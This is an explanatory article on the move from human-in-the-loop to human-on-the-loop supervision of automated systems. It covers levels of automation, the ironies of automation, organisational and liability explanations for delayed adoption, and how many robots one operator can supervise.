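# The shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control in autonomous operations

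## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of dividing authority between a person and an automatic system. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by default while a person supervises it and can intervene. Engineers, military planners and lawyers use these terms about aircraft, factories, cars and weapons, and more recently about software that makes decisions or writes code. In many of these fields, people moved from approving to supervising years after the machines seemed able to support the change, and researchers disagree about why. Their explanations are hard to judge without first defining the terms, because two people who say "on the loop" may mean quite different arrangements.

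In a chemical plant, for example, a sensor measures the pressure in a storage tank, and a small computer, the controller, compares the reading with a limit and determines that a vent valve should open. If the operator is in the loop, a request appears on the control-room screen and the valve stays shut until the operator presses a button. If the operator is on the loop, the valve opens without waiting for approval. The screen shows that it has opened, and the operator can close it, or switch the controller off and work the valve by hand.

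Suppose the operator is away for five minutes checking a pump. If the valve needs approval, it stays shut and the pressure keeps rising. If the operator only supervises, the valve opens on time, but a faulty sensor could also open it at normal pressure, and the tank would vent for five minutes before anyone noticed. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much harm a delay would do and how hard the action is to undo. The choice also affects workload. In a plant with two hundred such valves, someone must answer every request under the approval rule, but only deal with the doubtful ones under supervision.

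### The control loop and its supervisor

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator (such as a motor, heater or valve) changes the process, and the sensor measures the result. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the term to the open and closed loops of control theory. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" it cites is a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, which described a computer directing aircraft without the human controller in the loop.

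A person driving an ordinary car controls it through several nested loops at once. Steering and braking happen over milliseconds to seconds, lane changes and junctions over seconds to minutes, and route choice over minutes to hours. A driver who switches on automatic steering and speed control has left the innermost loop but may still be in the other two. A statement that a human is in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loop.

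Engineers call on-the-loop control "supervisory control". A machine with its own sensors, actuators and computer runs by itself for short periods and under limited conditions, while a person sets its goals, watches it from a distance, and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls. Much of the early thinking concerned undersea robot arms, which were hard to steer movement by movement because the water was murky and signals were delayed.

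An experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s shows how an operator and a computer can divide the work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again, until low resistance showed that the nut was free. The computer ran this loop without help. The operator had chosen the task and taught the arm its positions, and could take over at any moment by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button.

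Later accounts of supervisory control divide the supervisor's job into six tasks: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience. Most definitions of "on the loop" single out intervention. In the arrangement that Bainbridge (1983) examined, the person is also responsible for handling abnormal conditions.

### The ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale that most later writers use to describe levels of control between manual and automatic. The report reviewed underwater search, recovery and manipulation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though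 Sheridan and Verplank had not intended them to.

The original table runs to three pages. Later authors usually reprint a condensed version, which comes out as follows for the valve.

| Level | What happens at the valve |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help. The operator decides and acts. |
| 2 | The computer lists all the available actions. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few. |
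| 4 | The computer recommends one action. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The computer allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the operator. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it. |
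| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the operator. |

The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. If the operator does nothing, that counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6, so a lapse of attention can let an action go ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. The computer can be equally capable at both levels, since the same sensor, calculation and valve can work under either rule.

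Level 7 also counts as human-on-the-loop control if the operator can still halt or reverse the machine's actions. At each higher level, the operator learns less about what has happened, and at some point supervision effectively ends.

The line between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can blur from both sides in a control room, even though it is sharp on paper. A system that gives the operator half a second to veto an action is formally at level 6 but practically at level 7. An operator who must approve four hundred requests in a shift, and who has found the computer right nearly every time, may start approving them without reading. The plant is then operating at something close to level 6, although its manuals specify level 5.

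Another weakness of the scale is that it has only one dimension. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers grade four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A valve controller may gather and analyse its readings without human involvement but leave the choice of action to the operator. Whether such a system has a human in the loop is a question about one function, usually the choice of action, and the answer gives little information about the other three.

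### "Man on the loop" in aircraft and weapons

The phrase "on the loop" had entered American military planning by 2009. In its flight plan for unmanned aircraft through 2047, the United States Air Force (2009) assumed that good command and control would make possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of the aircraft. The Air Force thus treated the new phrase as another name for supervisory control, an idea engineers had used since the 1970s.

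Further on, the planners predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would watch the machine carry out some of its decisions. The loop here is a different one, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that military thinkers use to describe a fight. The planners expected computers to shorten this cycle to a tiny fraction of a second, too fast for a pilot to approve each step. People would instead monitor operations and be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission. Commanders would also set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops.

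One aircraft can therefore have a human on the loop for one function and in the loop for another. Colonel Brandon Baker, the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, described such an arrangement when the service released a later plan for small unmanned aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted to replace the pilot who controls one aircraft with a pilot in charge of a largely autonomous fleet, but a human would still decide on airstrikes.

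The terms reached a much wider public through Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report used an existing scheme, noting that robotic weapons "are often divided" into three classes. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input or interaction.

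The three classes match the levels fairly well, with the human command at level 5 and the override at 6 or 7. But Human Rights Watch added a qualification that the ten levels lack. It counted as fully autonomous any weapon that allows a human on the loop but is effectively out of the loop "because the supervision is so limited". It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that rubber-stamp oversight would not be effective. On this view, an override button puts a human on the loop only if a person could use it in time and with enough knowledge. An override also depends on a data link, and Air Force planners conceded that no link is completely certain to get a message through. If the link fails and the aircraft carries on with its mission, nobody is on the loop.

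### Competing definitions: cars and European guidelines

In road transport, the terms came to depend on the driver's attention. Merat and colleagues, who belonged to a working group of researchers and manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan, reported that even these specialists disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. They defined the terms by whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. A driver who monitors while an automatic system controls the car is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, so someone lost in thought while steering an ordinary car is out of the loop even though no automation is present.

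Merat and colleagues argue that monitoring requires more than looking at the road. It also requires situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They also insist that in, on and out of the loop are regions of a continuum. For example, a car that steers itself but passes steering forces back through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

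These definitions conflict with the ones based on approval and veto. Applied to the tank, they would put the operator who approves every opening of the valve *on* the loop, because the operator monitors the process but has no physical control of it. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, the same operator is clearly in the loop. Judging by authority, in turn, puts a driver asleep in a self-steering car on the loop, because the car would yield to a hand on the wheel, even though the driver is out of the loop when judged by attention.

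"In the loop" and "on the loop" work best as names for arrangements, which a designer or an employer can set in advance. "Out of the loop" works best as a name for the state of a person who neither controls the process nor follows it closely enough to intervene well. People can drift into that state under either arrangement. Arrangements and states also have to be checked differently. An inspector can read an approval rule in the software, but establishing that a driver is monitoring takes cameras, eye-tracking or tests of response, and a driver can look at the road without understanding what is about to happen there.

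The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence defined the terms differently again in its 2019 ethics guidelines. For the group, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which it considered often impossible and often undesirable. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. Including design broadens the term considerably, since the engineer who set the pressure limit in the valve controller, months before anyone installed it, would be exercising part of this oversight. Human Rights Watch counts a person as on the loop only if they can override the machine's actions, so design choices do not qualify. A company could therefore truthfully describe a product as having a human on the loop under the European guidelines but not under Human Rights Watch's 2012 classification of weapons.

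### The charge of "humanwashing"

Some researchers would rather drop the metaphor because it has so many meanings. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that suppliers and commentators label AI decision systems "human in the loop" to suggest safety without disclosing what the human does, much as "greenwashing" suggests care for the environment. A typical definition requires only human input at some level, which almost any product could satisfy.

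Their argument rests on the difference between control and information. Early engineering diagrams showed a real loop, in which measurements flowed from the sensors and instructions flowed back to the actuators. In everyday speech, someone kept in the loop receives news but normally doesn't have to act on it. A system that scores patients or benefit claims resembles neither the diagrams nor a control room, because its data come from many places and its decisions do not routinely return to them. Saying that a person is "in the loop" of such a system therefore suggests reassuring control when the person may have only information. They are also critical of "on the loop", which usually means that a person could intervene but need not, and conveys little about what happens in practice.

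In interactive machine learning, people correct a model's outputs and the model improves, in a repeating loop. Machine-learning engineers often mean this process when they speak of a human in the loop. But this feedback trains the model and does not provide oversight of the model's decisions once it is in use.

Wilson and colleagues have some evidence that the reassurance is misplaced. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. They also point to an incentive for vagueness, since some European legal protections cover only decisions that a machine makes alone. Their own contribution is conceptual, and they have not yet observed overseers at work. They propose surveys and workplace studies to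 find out how often people override a system and how they understand their role.

The objection is hardest to answer for software that scores and recommends. It is weaker for valves, robot arms and vehicles, where sensors and actuators form a literal loop that a person can be inside or outside. Even the critics keep the distinction between levels 5 and 6, without using the loop metaphor. Wilson and colleagues say a designer must decide whether the machine needs a positive instruction to act (level 5) or acts unless someone halts it (level 6).

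They add that the default describes only a small part of the arrangement. A reader would also need to know who the people are, where they sit, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. For the tank, a full description might be that one operator in another building, who is also watching thirty other units, gets a line of text on a screen and has ten seconds to press a key. "Human on the loop" is an accurate label for that arrangement, but readers can tell very little from it about whether the arrangement would work.

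### Two senses of "bottleneck"

People who favour moving from approval to supervision often call the human a bottleneck. The word covers two limits that have different causes.

Keeping a human in the loop limits throughput. If an operator needs thirty seconds to check each request, a system that must wait for approval completes at most 120 actions an hour per operator, however fast its computer is. The United States Air Force described such a limit in 2009, when each operator could control only one aircraft. Transit between the launch site and the mission area could take several hours a day per aircraft, and an operator had to control the aircraft throughout. The planners' solution was a ground station from which one pilot and four sensor operators could run up to four aircraft at once during undemanding stretches of flight. They expected the associated changes in equipment, training and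 organisation to cut the number of operators needed for transit by up to 40%. The arrangement saved pilots, but four aircraft still needed five people because each aircraft required its own sensor operator.

The other limit is that the roles around a machine change slowly. An organisation has equipment that could act by default, but does not or cannot yet let it, because jobs, training, lines of authority and rules still assume a person in control. The flight plan sorted the work ahead into doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy, and only materiel covers equipment. Most staff in unmanned aviation served a single tour, so their experience stopped at about three years, and the planners wanted a proper career path. Civil aviation rules expected a pilot to see and avoid other aircraft, and nobody had defined how far or how widely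 a machine would have to "see" to comply. The planners wrote that as computers became able to act without human input, policy, law and doctrine would determine how much input a mission required.

The two limits require different evidence. A limit on throughput appears within a shift, when requests queue or aircraft wait for a pilot, and better displays or more trained operators will ease it. The slow change of roles appears over years, as a delay between when a machine could run under supervision and when an employer or regulator allows it to. The two are connected because letting machines act by default is one of the main ways to raise the number of actions per person, and an organisation can do that only after deciding who may grant permission, who will watch, and who answers for the result. A plant manager who complains that people are the bottleneck may mean that operators cannot approve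 requests fast enough, or that nobody has decided who may allow a valve to open automatically.

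## Five explanations for the delay

An employer may keep requiring human approval for years after an automated controller has begun to choose correctly in nearly every case. Engineers usually blame the few cases it still gets wrong. Psychologists point out how hard it is to supervise a machine well, and researchers who study organisations point to the jobs and training built around the old arrangement. Lawyers ask who would be held responsible for an accident. Other critics doubt that taking people out of the process was a sensible aim, and if they are right, some of the "delay" is good judgement. All five explanations can be partly true, but each implies a different pattern of who changes over and when.

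### Reliability and the rare case

In a plant that makes 10,000 automatic adjustments a day, a controller that handles 99.9% of cases still leaves ten for a person. These tend to be the awkward ones, such as an iced-up sensor or two faults at once. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The process plants she wrote about might run and shut down automatically while people handled start-up and anything abnormal, sometimes because automating a particular mode of operation would cost more than the product justified.

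It also takes a long time to measure how often rare failures happen. Suppose the controller on a storage tank has opened the vent valve 3,000 times without a mistake. An engineer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, because a controller with that rate would complete 3,000 openings without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05). To show that the rate is below one in a million, the plant would need about three million openings without a mistake, including some in rare conditions. A machine can therefore seem able to run alone long before anyone has enough evidence to rely on it. On this view, much of the delay is the time it takes to collect that evidence.

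If employers are waiting for reliable machines, they should move from approval to supervision soon after the exception rate falls. Closed, steady processes should move first and open, changeable ones last, and firms with equally reliable machines should move at about the same time. A steep fall in exceptions followed by years of unchanged approval rules would count against this explanation. The exception rate has to be adjusted for severity, though, because a controller that stops safely and calls an operator once an hour may be easier to leave alone than one that vents toxic gas once a year.

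### Supervision as the harder job

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from complex systems to eliminate their errors. Barry Strauch, who is retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes those calls in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of Automation*. He counts her paper among the works that explained why removing operators would make matters worse.

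Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, begins with the manual skill that an operator needs to take over from the computer. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overshoot and correct too hard, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to correct, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. If the pressure in a tank then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running, because it usually means that something has already gone wrong.

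Operators' knowledge of the process also fades. They learn how it behaves by acting on it and observing the results, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need a picture of the plant's current state, made up of predictions and plans as much as readings, and this takes time to build. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this and must decide with very little information.

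The supervisor must also notice the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

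Finally, she argues that nobody can verify each decision as the computer makes it, because a computer following fully specified rules can weigh more variables than a person, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Designers could make the computer work slowly, using methods a person can follow, but it would then lose some of the efficiency that justified buying it.

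Better automation should make human intervention worse, because as failures become rarer, the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms at least get regular practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also identified cases where the problem does not arise. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine can shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The problem is greatest for systems that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight, but that give a person some time to act. Even there, automation can help. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath and Young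 in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks.

The ironies explain more directly why supervision goes badly than why it is adopted late. Managers could remove a plant's approval rule, see good results for several years and discover only in the first emergency that operators had lost their skills. Human limits cause a delay only if managers foresee the problem or learn of it from accidents elsewhere, or if operators resist. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked such behaviour to skill, which gave operators both status and confidence that they could take over. Requiring approval does not fully solve the problem either, because approvers can begin to approve actions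 without checking them. Strauch judged that the problems were still unresolved after more than three decades of research.

### Jobs and training built around the old machine

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London studied the matter in coal mines. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), Eric Trist recalls how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire in about 1949. In unmechanised mines, small self-organised groups had carried out the whole cycle of getting coal. Mechanised "longwall" mining, which works one long face of coal, replaced these groups with large numbers of men who each did a single task, while supervisors coordinated them from outside. Productivity failed to keep pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism among miners averaged 20%. In one new seam, however, Bamforth found that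 men had revived the self-managing group at a higher level of mechanisation, with low absenteeism, few accidents and high output.

The idea of the socio-technical system came from this work, which Trist and Bamforth first published in 1951. Trist treated an organisation as a combination of people and equipment whose performance depends on how well the two fit. If the Tavistock researchers were right, managers could choose how to organise work around a new technology, and a firm that bought new machines but kept the old jobs would get poor results. Engineers had assumed that each technology dictated its own form of organisation.

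Trist, Higgin and colleagues later tested this directly in *Alternative Work Organizations* (revised from chapters of a 1963 book) by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated through tasks and shifts.

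| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |

The output figures already allow for the conventional face's poorer haulage. The gap arose mainly because the groups made work for one another. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on yards cut, left coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers set roof supports without much thought for the men who would have to move them. This extra work took up a quarter of all working time on the conventional face and practically none on the composite face.

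Trist and colleagues warned that comparing one pair of coal faces can show which method did better but not the usual size of the difference, and that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the worst composite ones. Pay also complicates the comparison, because the composite team had a shared output bonus and the conventional groups did not. A second comparison, between two composite teams in the same pit under the same pay agreement, partly addresses this problem. The team that rotated its men more freely consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal. When the work grew heavier, absence rose only in the other team.

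The study also offers a reason for delay. The conventional form was more common, and managers regarded the poorly performing face as normal and well run. When the researchers presented their results, the managers did not at first believe that work organisation could be responsible. The agreement for composite working took a year to negotiate. Once it was in force, the deputies, the first-line supervisors, no longer had to chase each task, and several felt their jobs had vanished. Most found a new role managing the link between the face and the rest of the seam. They had moved from directing each step to overseeing a process that ran without them, although miners did the work rather than an automatic machine.

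The economic historian Paul David found a similar lag in the electrification of American factories. Electric motors had been available since the 1880s, but in 1899 they provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and David (1990) estimated that they needed roughly two more decades to reach half. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the design of steam-powered factories slowed the adoption of electric motors. Each factory had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to machines that had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. Early adopters replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

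The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that factories could then do without the heavy shafting, spread out on a single storey and arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. One department could stop for changes while the others kept running. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

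Slow reorganisation was only part of the cause. David and Wright also point to the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, and to old plants that still worked too well for replacement to be worthwhile. An owner who runs a sound steam plant until it wears out is making a reasonable financial decision, which can be explained without reference to habits or training. Industrial wages were also 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices after 1920 than a decade before, which gave firms another reason to reorganise their workforces.

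More recent data show similar losses during adjustment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and three colleagues, used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that firms adopting AI in production lost productivity and profit at first and gained only later, which gives firms that expect such losses a reason to wait. Among older establishments, about a third of the losses came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the technology "requires systemic change", which causes friction, particularly at established firms.

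If organisation is the obstacle, firms with the same machines should differ for years in how much they let those machines do. New sites should change sooner than old ones, and the change should come with new job descriptions and training, whether or not the machines have just improved. However, firms' freedom to choose how they organise work may have limits. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, report that self-managing groups in British mines survived new pay systems and several new technologies, but not full automation combined with surveillance of the work.

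### Someone to answer for the outcome

An approval rule identifies who authorised each decision. If a tank vents when it should not, investigators know which operator approved it, even if the operator pressed the button without thinking. If the valve opens unless someone intervenes, the blame could fall on the supervisor who failed to step in, the engineer who set the pressure limit, the manufacturer, or the manager who abolished the approval step. Until a law, a court or a contract settles who is responsible, a cautious employer has reason to keep the approval step even if it never prevents an accident.

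Public opinion can have the same effect. Bainbridge listed the public's refusal to accept high-risk systems with no human component among the reasons people would always have a substantial part in automated systems. The US Air Force's plans to automate flying but leave airstrikes to a human are consistent with this view. Accountability could explain the difference, since killing someone calls for a responsible person more than holding a course does. But telling a target from a bystander is also harder than holding a course, so the reliability explanation fits these plans too.

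If accountability determines the timing, changes should cluster around new statutes, licences, insurance terms and court rulings. The same machine, with the same error rate, should run under approval in one country and under supervision in another. Approval should last longest for grave and irreversible actions, and persist even where reviewers agree to everything. Where legal protections cover only fully automatic decisions, companies should keep a person in the process even if that person does very little.

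Timing alone would be weak evidence. Regulators often wait for proof of reliability before they grant permission, so a rule that changes just after the machines improve fits both explanations. Stronger evidence would be a legal change with an unrelated cause, such as an election or a ruling about a different industry, followed by a change in how firms use machines they already own.

### A mistaken goal

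The explanations so far treat the person in the process as something employers would remove if they could. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, reject that premise and trace it to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who in 1951 proposed dividing work between people and machines according to what each does better. In their view, this comparison makes people look like unreliable machines whose variability designers should suppress. They call that variability "an indispensable asset" because designers work from an imagined version of a job, and people have to make up the difference between that version and the real job.

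Their example comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres by Cook and Woods. A hospital had introduced new monitors for patients on heart-lung bypass. As delivered, the monitors did not let staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before every operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and arranged the readings in a window they chose. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it each time. An observer who counted only alarms and failures would have missed this work. If a manager had cut the technicians' time for it, staff would have lost the ability to follow those changes in blood pressure.

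The European Commission's Industry 5.0 programme, which calls for human-centred industry, similarly assumes that people's contribution is valuable. On this account, a firm that keeps people involved after the machine seems ready may understand its own process better than the outsiders who call it slow. If this account is right, firms that removed too many people should notice the loss and bring some back.

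One obvious objection is that the hospital had bought badly designed monitors, and that better ones would have made the extra work unnecessary. Hollnagel and Dekker answer that some gap will always remain, because no designer can fully know the conditions in which people will use a product. This general claim is almost impossible to refute, since anything useful a worker does can count as filling a gap. Rehiring is a more definite test, but only if the reason for it is known. A firm that recalls operators because its machine keeps failing has learned that the machine was less reliable than it thought. Evidence for the mistaken-goal explanation would have to come from firms whose machines worked as specified but which still found that quality, flexibility or improvement suffered without people.

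### Where the explanations overlap and where they part

A simple calculation shows how all five can apply to one valve. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's choice is wrong and *H* the harm if a wrong action runs its course. An approver prevents a share *a* of that harm by refusing, and a supervisor prevents a share *s* by stepping in afterwards. Asking for approval costs *c* more per action than supervising, in labour, waiting and mistaken refusals. Approval is then worth keeping as long as

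*p* × *H* × (*a* − *s*) > *c*

Suppose one opening in a thousand is wrong, each wrong opening costs $20,000, and an approver prevents 80% of that harm while a supervisor prevents 30%. Approval then saves $10 more per opening than supervision, which justifies a cost of $2. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, approval saves only $1 more, and the plant should switch to supervision.

That is the reliability explanation, which depends on *p*. Bainbridge's argument concerns *s*, which should shrink as the machine improves. If *s* drops from 30% to 10% in the example, approval saves $1.40 instead of $1, which is closer to justifying it but still too little. Her reasoning also applies to *a*. If approvers become so inattentive that they stop no more harm than supervisors do, approval saves nothing at any error rate. Better training and displays can raise *s*, but the plant must pay to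 redesign the jobs before it gains anything, and that expense is the core of the organisational explanation. Liability changes how much of *H* falls on the employer, and the change may depend on whether a person approved the action. If people also improve the work in ways other than catching errors, that is a separate benefit on the left-hand side, and it would remain even if *p* fell to zero.

The explanations come apart when one condition changes and the others stay fixed.

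| Main cause of delay | The machine makes far fewer errors | The employer redesigns jobs and training | The law settles who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Supervision soon replaces approval | Little change | Little change |
| Human limits | Takeovers become rarer but go worse | Takeovers go better if staff get real practice | Little change |
| Organisation | Old sites keep approval, new sites drop it | Supervision soon replaces approval | Little change |
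| Accountability | Approval stays | Approval stays | Supervision replaces approval where the law permits it |
| Mistaken goal | People stay where they improve ordinary work | People do different work but stay in the process | Only purely formal approvals disappear |

Outside a laboratory, such changes seldom come one at a time. A firm that buys a better machine usually retrains its staff in the same year, and a regulator may relax a rule because of that machine's record. The most useful comparisons therefore hold the machine constant, as Trist and colleagues did with their two coal faces. Comparing an old and a new site of the same company can separate the effects of organisation from those of reliability, provided both sites handle equally difficult cases. Comparing the same product in two jurisdictions can isolate the effect of the law. Evidence on human limits has to come from takeovers,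 and from whether equally trained people respond more slowly or less accurately as failures become rarer. A plant's overall accident rate cannot show this, because it can fall while each remaining takeover goes worse.

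## How many machines one person can supervise

Much of the extra cost of approval is wages, so the financial case for moving to supervision depends on how many fewer people supervision needs. A hypothetical fleet of 100 identical delivery robots illustrates the arithmetic.

### Staffing an approval rule

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 makes 60 decisions an hour that need approval, such as whether to cross a side street, and a person takes 10 seconds to look at the camera image and answer. The 6,000 requests made each hour would take 16.7 hours of work, so at least 17 people must be on duty at all times. Covering every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours each would require 72 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

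Those 17 people would be busy 98% of the time, which is probably too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would raise the number on duty to 24.

The company could also ask for fewer approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for software agents that work across organisations, recommends a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It also recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. If only one robot decision in ten needed approval, the company would need 1.7 people to review them instead of 16.7, but the other nine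 decisions would no longer have a human in the loop.

### The fan-out formula

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do and give the instruction. While one robot runs unattended, the person can deal with *NT*/*IT* others, so

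fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If a delivery robot runs for 117 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, its fan-out is 117/3 + 1 = 40, and 100 robots need 2.5 people. The formula also reproduces the approval figure. A robot that runs for 50 seconds and then needs a 10-second approval has a fan-out of 6, so 100 robots need 16.7 people. Supervision saves labour here because the robots need attention much less often, even though each interaction takes 18 times as long.

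Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which robot needs help most and then recall or rediscover what it was doing. They thought this switching was probably the largest factor limiting fan-out, however capable the robots became.

The formula also assumes that no robot ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (*WT*), which includes both the time a machine spends in a queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help:

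fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If the delivery robots wait two minutes on average, fan-out falls from 40 to 117/5 + 1, or about 24. The correction is rough, because a queued robot loses working time but doesn't take up the operator's. Waiting time also depends on fleet size, so a figure measured with ten robots may not hold for forty. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

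The estimates of these waits came from an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, so the evidence for differences between versions is weak.

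### Tests with human operators

Olsen and a colleague, Stephen Wood, tested the idea in 2004. In *Fan-out*, they had groups of eight people race for cash prizes by directing simulated robots through mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average.

| Type of robot | Active robots, many obstacles | Active robots, fewer obstacles |
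|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same people with the same controls could manage anywhere from one or two robots to nine, depending on the robot and the terrain. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone, but the results were too high. In the races, people redirected robots before they got stuck, or gave them short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots. Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with the average time a robot made progress after a command, which fitted better. They could not observe interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the formula and checked whether it was the same for all three robots, as it should be with identical controls. It was the same on a large display, but on a smaller one it was higher for the simplest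 robots, each of which took up nearly all of a person's attention.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, asked twelve people to direct teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. Operators collected more objects as the teams grew to six robots, but eight robots brought no further gain. With six or eight, operators also left more robots behind in the maze. The practical limit was therefore between four and six robots.

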